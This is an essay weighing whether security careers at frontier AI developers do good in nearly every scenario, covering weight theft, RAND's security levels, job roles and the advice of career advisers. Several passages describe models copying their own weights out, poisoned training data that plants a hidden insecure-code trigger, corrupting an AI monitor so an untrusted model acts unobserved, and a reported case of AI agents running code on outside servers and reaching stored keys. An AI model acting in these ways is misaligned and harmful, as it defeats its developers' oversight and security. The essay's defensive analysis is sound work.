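# Information security careers at AI developers: are they robustly positive?

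## What do security staff at an AI developer protect, and from whom?

Information security is the work of stopping people and programs from reading, altering or disabling systems and data without permission. At frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models, much of this work would be familiar to a security engineer at any large technology firm. It includes managing passwords, software updates, access logs and locked doors. But frontier developers also hold an unusually valuable kind of file that foreign intelligence services and others might want. Some people take these jobs mainly because they hope to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

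### Model weights

A language model has a fixed structure, its architecture, and a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well, and their final values hold nearly everything it has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, put the size of a frontier model's weights in the terabytes. That is large for a file, but anyone who can access it can in principle copy it.

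RAND cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Developers also have to gather the data and work out the methods. A thief who copies the finished weights skips all of this and needs only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power to run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that this computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word).

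RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), stresses that a stolen model file quickly becomes useful, because whoever holds it can run the model or train it further for their own purposes without doing any research. The developer also loses control over how people use the model. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

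A stolen copy of a model can be worth as much as the training run that produced it, at least for a while. The copy does not improve by itself, and newer models overtake it. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a leak spread over months or years may leave the thief with a model no longer worth having. Security staff can therefore protect a model almost as well by slowing a theft as by preventing it.

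### Research secrets, data, code and buildings

Developers also want to protect what they know about making models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one model, a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

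Secrets of this kind are harder to guard than weights. A developer can keep the weights on a few closely watched servers, but a good idea may be only a few lines long and can be found in code, documents, slides and people's heads. Experts at RAND's workshop said that some of the most important ideas in the field could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The worry with training data is often tampering, because someone who plants material in it may be able to change how the finished model behaves. Much of the data comes from public sources, so secrecy protects only part of it. An intruder can copy code or insert something into it. Data centres need guarding because they house the chips and the weights, though Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own machines. Developers also hold their customers' data.

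Security engineers describe what they are defending in terms of three properties, which IAPS's *AI Integrity*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applies to AI:

- **Confidentiality** means that secrets stay secret. A spy who copies a model's weights breaks it.
- **Integrity** means that nobody has secretly altered the system or its data. An attacker breaks it by planting examples in the training data that teach the model to serve the attacker's interests, even if no file ever leaves the building.
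- **Availability** means that systems work when people need them. A saboteur who shuts down a data centre halfway through a training run breaks it.

A rival with an equally good model has little reason to steal a developer's model but may have a strong reason to sabotage the developer. Thiergart expects this incentive to grow once AI systems do much of the research on their successors, because a delay of a few weeks could then determine who stays ahead.

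### The attackers and the five security levels

RAND ranks attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to which attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
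| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with few resources but real access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with the help of a state |
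| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

The levels are cumulative, and RAND gives sample measures for each. A company at SL1 uses ordinary commercial products sensibly, with multifactor login, regular updates and a reputable cloud provider. At SL2 it does the basics everywhere and keeps the weights on servers and off laptops. At SL3 the defenders assume that an attacker already has some access, so they cut the number of people who can reach the weights and make everyone else use software that makes the weights hard to copy. They also set up two independent layers of defence. SL4 calls for four layers, and for hardware that enforces the most important rules, because a leading state probably knows of undisclosed software flaws. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations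 a year of the size SL4 is meant to stop.

SL5 calls for eight layers. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations, whereas it says SL1 to SL4 systems "likely" stop the attackers they are meant to stop. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that most frontier developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3.

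Insiders are at the same level as criminal gangs because robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures differ. Insiders don't need to break in, as with Thiergart's example of a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Outsiders can also get inside help through bribery, extortion or getting a recruit hired, which are among the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND lists. Other methods on the list need little skill or money. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer cost $180 when RAND wrote. In the 2026 study, experts judged that even the weakest attackers could use exposed passwords, exploit badly configured systems and trick staff, since these attacks succeed through the defender's mistakes.

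The newest potential threat is the AI model itself. Developers now give models access to code and internal systems, much as they do with employees, and a model with bad aims could try to sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the developer's systems. Thiergart urges developers to treat models as a new type of insider threat.

### What SL5 would require

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft specification of the top level, written for the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that works with engineers from the developers, data-centre firms and government. Version 0.1 concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of choosing to.

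In the draft, the developer does its research on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models under tighter rules.

A physical cap limits how much data can leave an enclave, so even an intruder who has beaten every other defence needs a long time to move terabytes of weights out. Rinberg and colleagues show that without a tight limit, an attacker who controls the servers could quickly steal a model by hiding pieces of its weights in the answers sent to users. If the model takes up 1 terabyte and the servers send about 1 terabyte of answers a day, the whole model could be out in roughly a day. The researchers cut the usable share of this traffic to under 0.5% by checking whether each answer is one that the model would really have produced, which stretches the theft to more than 200 days.

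The limits on staff access are meant to guard against people whom an attacker has bribed, threatened or planted. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of vetting and monitoring. Only people in the top grade would be allowed into the most protected areas unescorted, and they would have to go in pairs. Critical operations on the models would need two people's approval. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a determined state.

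Outside software may contain flaws or code that an attacker planted, and nobody can inspect millions of lines of other people's code. So the enclaves run as little software as possible, and only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. RAND's version of SL5 is stricter and requires that the developer either wrote the software or got it from an extremely reliable source.

All of this interferes with ordinary work. The draft requires data transfers above the cap to use encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures of this kind. Some thought weights could never be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

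### The jobs

Infrastructure security engineers build the defences. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) describes an engineer who designs and runs the systems that issue passwords and digital keys to people and programs, divides networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest, and protects the process that turns engineers' code into running software. The engineer also does threat modelling, which means working out how somebody would attack a system and building controls to stop it. Anthropic asks for at least eight years of software engineering experience and offers $405,000 to $485,000 a year. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* describes an equivalent team that protects the clusters of AI chips, the networks and storage around them, and the firmware, the low-level software built into the machines. OpenAI has also advertised for a *Data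 Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* to design and install protection for the data centres.

Detection and response staff look for attackers who get past those defences. They write rules that flag suspicious activity and adjust the ones that raise too many false alarms. When an alert looks real, they investigate, work out what the intruder touched and coordinate the response. Anthropic advertised a *Security Engineer, Detection & Response* role at $300,000 to $405,000, with turns on call. A version paid in pounds was listed at £255,000 to £325,000.

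Insider-risk staff use similar tools on their colleagues. In OpenAI's job listing for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, the engineer looks for staff who misuse their access or take intellectual property, and supplies evidence when the human resources and legal departments investigate somebody. The engineer must also judge how much inconvenience a new control should impose on everyone else. The job pays $266,000 to $385,000 plus equity.

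Red teamers attack their own employer's systems to find weaknesses before someone else does. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* is a senior red-team post focused on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to a job board's summary, a similar post, *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Security*, involves simulated attacks on OpenAI's agents Codex and Operator and joint exercises with the defenders, and pays $277,600 to $490,000.

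Hardware security has grown as developers design their own chips. OpenAI's *Systems Software Engineer, Security, First-Party Hardware* works with chip designers and manufacturers on the company's own machines. A job board's copy of the advertisement lists pay of $266,000 to $445,000 and tasks that include giving each device an identity that nobody can forge and reviewing how a server checks its software before starting up. A neighbouring team, which advertised for a *Security Engineer, Host Assurance*, tries to make physical servers trustworthy whichever supplier provides them.

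Managers spend more of the week on people and deadlines. Anthropic has sought an engineering manager to lead its cloud security team, set controls for model weights and training data, and stay involved in the technical work. It has also sought a programme manager to turn the security promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy into projects that several departments finish on time. In that policy, Anthropic publicly commits to matching safeguards to what its models can do.

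Anthropic's *Security Labs Engineer* post, which pays $405,000 to $485,000, is closer to research. The engineer runs experiments of about six months each on questions the company cannot yet answer. In one project, the engineer builds a mock research site under extreme isolation and measures how much it slows researchers down. Another tests whether researchers can do their jobs without direct access to the raw weights. The engineer works alongside the research teams, records where their work breaks down, and writes up the results for the people who will design the real systems.

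## What does it mean to call these jobs robustly positive, and who says so?

A job is robustly positive if taking it does good in nearly every scenario with a serious chance of being true, which is a stricter standard than doing good on average. Career advisers who worry about AI risk have come close to saying that security jobs at frontier developers meet this standard, though most were cautious and they did not all mean the same thing.

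### How the advice developed

An early version of the argument appeared in 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. In *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, Zabel and Muehlhauser expected states and others to attack the leading AI projects, and gave two reasons to worry about theft. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk, which both worked on at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving.) Malicious or careless people might steal very advanced AI and be the first to deploy it. Theft could also worsen a race between developers, so that they deployed their systems in haste and left too little time for safety research and testing. They explain in a footnote that a developer may be so far ahead that no rival could catch up during a few months of safety checks, but its leaders will be less willing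 to spend those months if somebody could steal the model in the meantime.

Zabel and Muehlhauser wrote that a new member of a security team could do a lot of good if they were better than the person who would otherwise have had the job, or understood the risks of AI better. They thought the career worth exploring further, but were "especially wary of making strong recommendations" and told readers to do their own research. When a reader asked in the comments for the arguments against the career, one of the authors mainly remembered a worry that there might be too few high-impact jobs of this kind. The exchange did not cover whether the work could do harm. Another reader applied for a six-month rotation in security engineering at Google because of the post.

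By January 2023 the advice had become firmer. In a review for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, Jarrah Bloomfield called security "a safe option" compared with other technology jobs, because it may carry less risk of a negative impact. Bloomfield argued that preventing attacks generally makes the world safer, even when it is unclear whether the organisation under attack does any good. Much of the harm from a breach can fall on people outside the company, such as customers who trusted it with their private information.

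This is a good argument for protecting customers' data. But it covers only the damage from a successful attack, and a developer that no longer fears theft may also change how it behaves. Bloomfield did think the choice of employer affects how much good the job does. Security staff often achieve little at organisations that only want to satisfy regulators.

In April 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* ranked information security among the best careers the organization had researched. The article said the path has "limited personal downsides" because people who train for it and never find a high-impact job still have skills that employers want. This covers the risk to the reader's own career, not the risk to other people.

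80,000 Hours comes closest to calling these jobs robustly positive in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024). It says "it's complicated" whether people should take jobs at these companies in general. It recommends avoiding most of them unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders, because they mainly help the company succeed and speed up progress towards very powerful AI. It makes exceptions for a few kinds of work, including safety research and information security, which it thinks can reduce risk even at a company that is making things more dangerous overall. It guesses that securing powerful systems is "beneficial regardless of how responsible the company is overall", and that working in communications is not. This guess is a claim of robustness, but only across different employers.

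Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a broader argument that security is "quite robustly important" in an interview in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). Karnofsky had tried to imagine different ways the future could go well, and in almost all of them no evil person steals the model's weights. A thief can strip out a model's safety training, so on this view nobody should want a state with bad values to have the model, whether they worry most about AI with bad aims, AI that helps people build weapons, or something more esoteric.

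The argument assumes that the thief has worse values than the owner. Karnofsky says this, and wants "people with good values" to control more of the powerful systems. If the owner has bad values instead, keeping everyone else away from the model may make things worse. Security could also be part of nearly every good future and many bad ones, since someone who used AI to seize power would want strong protection for the weights too.

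The interviewer, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, tried to find objections. He suggested that a state might always be able to afford to steal a model, even at a cost of a billion dollars, and that security work would then only give people false comfort. Karnofsky replied that states can bungle difficult operations, that a delay of some months could be very valuable, and that a large number of security experts warning about an unsafe model would hardly comfort anyone. Wiblin, who had agreed with Karnofsky from the start, joked about failing to disprove the argument. They discussed at some length whether security work could succeed, but not whether its success could do harm.

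The latest version is 80,000 Hours' 2026 review, *AI security*. Besides protecting developers from theft, it covers containing AI systems that may have bad aims and checking that companies and countries keep to agreements about AI. The review recommends the career "for those with security experience" or people who can gain it quickly, a narrower group than in April 2023, when the main requirement was some technical aptitude.

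The review describes several downsides for the person doing the work. The field is young and its main ideas are still developing. Colleagues may know little about security, so new staff can expect little supervision or feedback and have to set their own direction. AI changes so fast that the work may not stay useful for long, and there is a chance that nobody will make much use of what they build. These problems could waste the person's effort or make the job frustrating, but none would leave the world worse off than if the person had done nothing.

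Elsewhere in the review, 80,000 Hours accepts that AI which is secure and does what its owners want could still become the focus of an arms race, or help whoever controls it to seize power on a global scale. It does not list these risks among the downsides of the career. It answers that governments can limit who trains powerful models, and that security experts are needed to check whether everybody complies. It adds that a treaty would be very hard to reach without secure systems, because the parties could not confirm what the others were building. This is a reasonable defence of security expertise in general, but a weaker defence of a job guarding one company's weights, because the work protects that company now even if a treaty is never agreed.

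### Three different claims

Someone who says that security work at AI developers is robustly good could mean any of these:

- More security at AI developers is good on average.
- More security at AI developers is good in nearly every scenario.
- One more person taking a security job at an AI developer is good in nearly every scenario.

Most of the arguments above support the claim about averages. Someone with a job offer who wants a robustly good career needs the claim about the effect of adding one more person, which is much harder to establish.

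An invented example shows the gap. Suppose there are only three scenarios, and more security would be very good in the first, slightly good in the second and very bad in the third. One extra hire provides a tenth of the added security. The hire also helps the employer release models a little sooner, which reduces value by 0.3 units in all three scenarios.

| Scenario | Probability | Value of more security | Value of one more hire |
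|---|---|---|---|
| A reckless group would otherwise steal the model | 60% | +10 | +0.7 |
| No serious thief tries | 20% | +1 | −0.2 |
| The owner uses the protected model to seize power | 20% | −10 | −1.3 |
| **Average** | | **+4.2** | **+0.12** |

More security is clearly good on average here, but there is a one-in-five chance that it helps the owner seize power, so it falls short of being good in nearly every scenario. The job has worse results than security itself and is harmful in scenarios with a combined probability of 40%. When no serious thief tries, a little more security is still worth having, but one hire adds so little that the harm from faster releases outweighs the benefit.

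### The test in symbols

Let s be a scenario, p(s) its probability, and V(s) the value of the job in that scenario, meaning how much better or worse things go if the person takes the job than if they don't. The job is good on average if

Σ p(s)V(s) > 0,

where the sum runs over all the scenarios. It is robustly positive if

V(s) > 0 for every s with p(s) ≥ ε,

where ε is the lowest probability that counts as serious.

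The value of the job can be broken down further:

V(s) = h × S(s) + c(s).

Here S(s) is the value of more security in the scenario, h is the share of it that this person adds beyond what the next candidate would have added, and c(s) is the value of everything else the job does, good or bad. In the example, h was 0.1 and c(s) was always −0.3. If the next candidate is nearly as good, h might be only 0.05, and the average value of the job falls from +0.12 to −0.09. Taking the job would then be bad on average even though more security is good on average. Zabel and Muehlhauser's condition about being better than one's replacement is therefore important, but later versions of the advice give it less prominence.

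The advisers do not say how large ε should be, and the choice can determine whether a job counts as robustly positive. The job in the example fails with a threshold of 10% but passes with one of 25%, because only the theft scenario is then likely enough to count. People can also change the result by dividing up the future differently. If they split the seizure of power into ten versions with a 2% chance each, and do the same with the scenario in which no serious thief tries, every harmful scenario drops below a 10% threshold and the job passes, even though the total chance of harm is the same. To avoid this, they should divide scenarios along the questions that people disagree about, such as who would steal the model and what its owner would do with it.

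A job can also be robustly positive and still do harm on average. Suppose it has a 99% chance of gaining 1 unit of value and a 1% chance of losing 1,000. It passes the robustness test at any threshold above 1%, but it loses about 9 units on average. Anyone who worries about unlikely catastrophes should therefore want a job to pass the robustness test and also be positive on average.

### Why people want robustness

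An average depends on probabilities, and in AI strategy nobody knows them well. If the chance that the owner seizes power rises from 20% to 27%, and the chance of a reckless theft falls by the same amount, the average value of the hire in the example drops below zero. Few people could say with confidence which figure is closer to the truth. A robustly positive job avoids this problem because it does good in every serious scenario.

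Careers also take a long time to change. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected the training to be very challenging, and someone who spends years on it may hold quite different views about AI by the end. That person is less likely to regret choosing a job that is good on many views.

People worry that some other work on AI safety may also increase risk. 80,000 Hours cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers widely regard it as a safety technique, and it has helped developers control their models, but it has also arguably sped up the whole field by making the models more useful. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much of such research reduces risk overall, but acknowledges that people disagree sharply about which research does. Working in security seems to let a technically skilled person avoid that disagreement.

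However, almost anything that makes a large difference to AI will do harm in some scenario, so a person who insists on a robustly positive job may end up with one that is harmless but not very useful. It is reasonable to accept a job that isn't robustly positive if it does enough good on average, as long as the person knows that it could also do harm.

### Does agreement between rival camps show robustness?

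Estimating V(s) for each scenario would take a lot of work. A shortcut is to ask whether people who otherwise disagree about AI all favour more security. Wiblin suggested this to Tantum Collins, who has worked on AI policy at the White House and Google DeepMind, in another interview from the 80,000 Hours compilation. High security at frontier developers appeals to people who worry about extinction. It also appeals to people who worry about national security, because it keeps dangerous technology from terrorists and rival states. Wiblin guessed, and Collins agreed, that most others would find it "really good or at worst neutral", and that a broad coalition might therefore support requiring it by law.

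This is sensible political advice but rather weak evidence of robustness, because the camps want security for different reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, that American developers must prepare for the full force of Chinese espionage because superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will decide military competition between countries. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that security would make races less dangerous and leave more time for safety work. Each camp may be right that security is good in the future it expects and by its own values, but calling security robustly good requires judging all of these futures by one set of values. Someone whose greatest fear is a single country dominating the world could support security for Zabel and Muehlhauser's reasons and still think it harmful in the future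 Aschenbrenner expects.

People also agree more easily when a proposal is vague. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed experts on 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. Agreement was remarkably high, and respondents who worked at the companies agreed more on average than those from universities or civil society. The researchers thought agreement would probably have been lower if they had specified how to carry out each practice. "Better security" is similarly easy to support, but RAND's experts disagreed on the more specific question of how many people should have access to the weights.

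The advisers are not very independent of one another. Zabel and Muehlhauser discussed their reasoning with staff at 80,000 Hours before publishing it. Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker where they worked, which is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The advisers may all be right, but their agreement should count for less than if they had reached the same view separately.

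People who agree that the weights should be as secure as possible could still disagree about whether to take the job. The kind of legal requirement Wiblin had in mind would apply to every frontier developer, whereas a new employee strengthens only one. Some people also object to working at these companies at all. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no major developer can notice that its safety efforts are failing and then stop, and that people who join will probably fail in the same way.

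Not everyone favours strong security. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, describes people who think that developers cannot protect their systems from the most capable states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. Brundage disagrees with them but calls their view reasonable.

Others doubt that security is always good, even when it works. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a country has more to gain from winning a race if nobody can steal the winning model. It concludes that better security is "not a totally safe win", but does not say that this effect is likely or that security does more harm than good. The post therefore challenges the claim that security is good in nearly every scenario, but not the claim that it is good on average. Jordan, in *Securing AI Labs could actually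 make things worse*, goes further, doubting what he calls the consensus that stronger security would be a good thing, but he concedes that the case for it is much stronger for people who worry mainly about misuse.

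## How much harm can security staff prevent?

If a thief could cause terrible harm with a frontier model, and only the owner's security staff can prevent the theft, their work is very valuable. It is less valuable if the thief would get in anyway or could get a similar model some other way.

### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, and running the copy is cheap by comparison. Closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped guide. Theft also saves time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a country's adversaries could erase years of its technological advantage by stealing weights, and could make AI races worse.

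The thief can then remove the safeguards. Developers usually filter a model's inputs and outputs, ban suspicious accounts, and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The filters and bans run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to a copy running elsewhere. The refusals are part of the stolen weights, but researchers have shown that people can undo them by training the model further on harmful examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data survives theft better, because the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against such retraining as defences added later, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

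In 2025 several developers added extra safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Somebody who stole one of these models and removed its safeguards would have a version that the developer had been unwilling to release.

A thief can also study the stolen copy for as long as they like. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to find flaws in a closed model by examining a similar open-weight model, which anyone can download. A stolen copy would be a better guide because it is the same model the developer's customers use.

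Finally, the thief can use the model with few of the restraints that apply to its owner. A developer whose model does serious harm can expect lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers, whereas a criminal gang has no commercial reputation to protect. The developer cannot see what the gang does with the copy, correct faults in it or switch it off, and once copies spread nobody can recall them. A state would probably keep a stolen model to itself, but a gang might sell it or post it online.

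### Tampering from outside

An attacker who cannot get the weights out may still be able to change the model. Suppose an attacker wants a developer's model to write insecure code whenever it works for a particular government. The attacker puts examples of this behaviour on websites that the developer is likely to collect, or breaks into a contractor that prepares training data. The developer trains the model and tests it, but sees nothing wrong because the behaviour appears only in that one situation. The government then installs the flawed code itself. The attacker needs no AI chips, since the developer pays to run the altered model. (Insiders could use similar methods to make a model secretly loyal to them, which is mostly a problem about power.)

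There is a good argument that tampering with a model would be easier than stealing it. A thief has to move terabytes of data out, and a developer can tightly limit outgoing data without stopping most research. But training requires enormous amounts of incoming data, and a harmful addition can be very small, so a volume limit strict enough to block tampering would also block training. A developer could therefore become very good at preventing theft and still be vulnerable to tampering.

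The developer's safety systems are an attractive target for attackers. Developers can use one AI model to monitor another that they do not fully trust. If an attacker corrupts the monitor, perhaps by slipping examples into its training data, the other model can pursue any bad aims it already has without being observed, even if the attacker never touches it. A model with good aims might also be at risk, because its developer is likely to put fewer controls around it, so an attacker who changed its aims would meet little resistance.

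Still, most attackers probably want a powerful model of their own more than they want to tamper with someone else's. Planting data is also an unreliable way to control a model, because the developer may filter out the data or undo its effects in later training. A state that makes a rival's AI uncontrollable may suffer too. So tampering may be easier than theft but less attractive, at least while countries do not see one another's AI as a military threat.

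### What has happened so far

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a developer may not notice when a thief copies its weights, and Brundage points out that the public may never find out about a hack. Still, without a confirmed case, the argument for weight security rests mainly on forecasts of what attackers will do.

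Attackers and insiders have taken other things. Bengio and colleagues mention a break-in to Microsoft's email systems. The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer Thiergart uses as an example. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The trade secrets the department describes concern Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, not model weights. During this period Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

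In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding had intended to benefit China's government or known that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret counts stood. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported a sentence of one year minus a day. The State Department has since imposed sanctions on Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and Ding is appealing.

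The uploads lasted almost as long as the prison sentence. A penalty of this size may not deter someone who hopes to found a company with what they take, so a lot depends on insider-risk staff, whose job is to notice the first upload.

In another 2026 incident, the attackers were AI models. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had run code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also got into OpenAI's systems and reached hundreds of stored passwords and digital keys. Thiergart had urged developers the year before to treat their models as possible insider threats.

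### How well developers defend themselves

If Thiergart's 2025 estimate of SL2 to SL3 is right, most frontier developers can probably stop a lone professional hacker, but perhaps not a well-funded criminal gang, and they have little chance against a leading state agency.

Some developers have committed to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, which is roughly what SL3 requires, while others have made no public commitment about security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the documents in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks, quotes one developer's pledge, based on RAND's recommendations, to tighten security "if and when" it sees evidence that its models have certain dangerous abilities. The developer says it will then make theft extremely difficult for criminals and other non-state attackers, and "eventually"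 for states. The evaluation gave this developer 0% for setting measurable security targets, without which outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has kept its word.

A promise to act later is also risky because some of the work is slow. Bengio and colleagues think developers could make some improvements fairly quickly if they coordinated, but that securing buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years. A developer that waits until it has a dangerous model to start will have to guard that model with whatever security it already has. This is a good reason to hire security staff early, but hiring can't give companies the classified information about attackers that governments hold.

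### Can anyone stop a state?

Some people think security efforts are futile against the most capable states, and they have many historical examples. Brundage, who disagrees, gives several of the best. Chinese hackers stole millions of security-clearance applications from the American government's personnel office. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz despite Iran's serious precautions, in an operation that reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Defenders have to protect every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Among the experts RAND consulted, some thought SL3 measures would be enough against everybody, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the top states.

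A second problem is that strong security slows a company down. Brundage thinks no developer could accept a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor. Requiring everyone to hold a government security clearance would not work either, since many key staff at American developers are not citizens. The companies therefore improve their security a little at a time. Brundage expected that, unless governments and other companies shared the work, this would be too slow to keep the most capable states away from the extremely powerful systems he thought would exist very soon.

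Developers probably cannot keep most of their research ideas secret, so Brundage suggests they focus on protecting the weights of a few especially important models, which might be achievable. Unlike ideas, weights are too large to memorise or pass on in conversation. Few people need direct access to them, since customers and most researchers only need to send the model questions and read its answers. A developer could therefore keep the weights on an isolated system with a few narrow, closely monitored connections. Brundage compares them to the cryptographic keys on which online shopping and email depend. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe.

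The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Owners can keep their most valuable keys offline most of the time, whereas a popular model has to run on many chips at once. However, Brundage sets a fairly modest standard for success, which is that stealing a model should cost much more than building an equivalent one. An operation of the size SL5 is meant to stop can cost up to $1 billion, which is more than developers have spent on many of their models. But this standard counts only money, and a state two years behind might willingly pay more than the price of a training run to save that time.

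As Karnofsky argued, a defence can also be useful even if it doesn't hold forever. A state whose spies are caught loses its access and reveals its methods, and the victim's government may retaliate. States have a limited number of skilled people, so if stealing from one developer takes 1,000 specialists several years, even a leading state can't do it to every developer.

Better security also reduces the number of groups that can steal a model, even if a few states still can. Suppose that each group with a stolen model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n groups does so is

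1 − 0.95ⁿ.

With 20 groups this is about 64%, and with three it is about 14%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why stopping criminals and weaker states could be very valuable. The states that could still steal the model would have their own reasons to keep it from terrorists, though they would need good security to do so. This argument is probably the best reply to the pessimists, because it holds even if they are right about the top states.

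But a thief who fails at one developer may try another. Brundage wrote in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. If the leader protects its weights well and the runner-up does not, a thief can steal the runner-up's model and be only a few months behind the leader. One developer's security therefore prevents more harm when its rivals are secure too.

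### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also use distillation to copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. It sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The new model has different weights but gains some of the original's abilities. Distillation is common and often legitimate, and developers also use it on their own models.

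In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of collecting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They said that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, and called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy for developing AI. According to Defense One (2026), the agencies also said that the Chinese government probably knew. CyberScoop says Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it.

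The companies spread their requests over many accounts and sent them through cloud providers, resellers and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from. Some also shared premium subscriptions. The agencies advised looking for suspicious prompts and accounts, sharing information with other companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*. This is work for security staff, but it is different from guarding weights.

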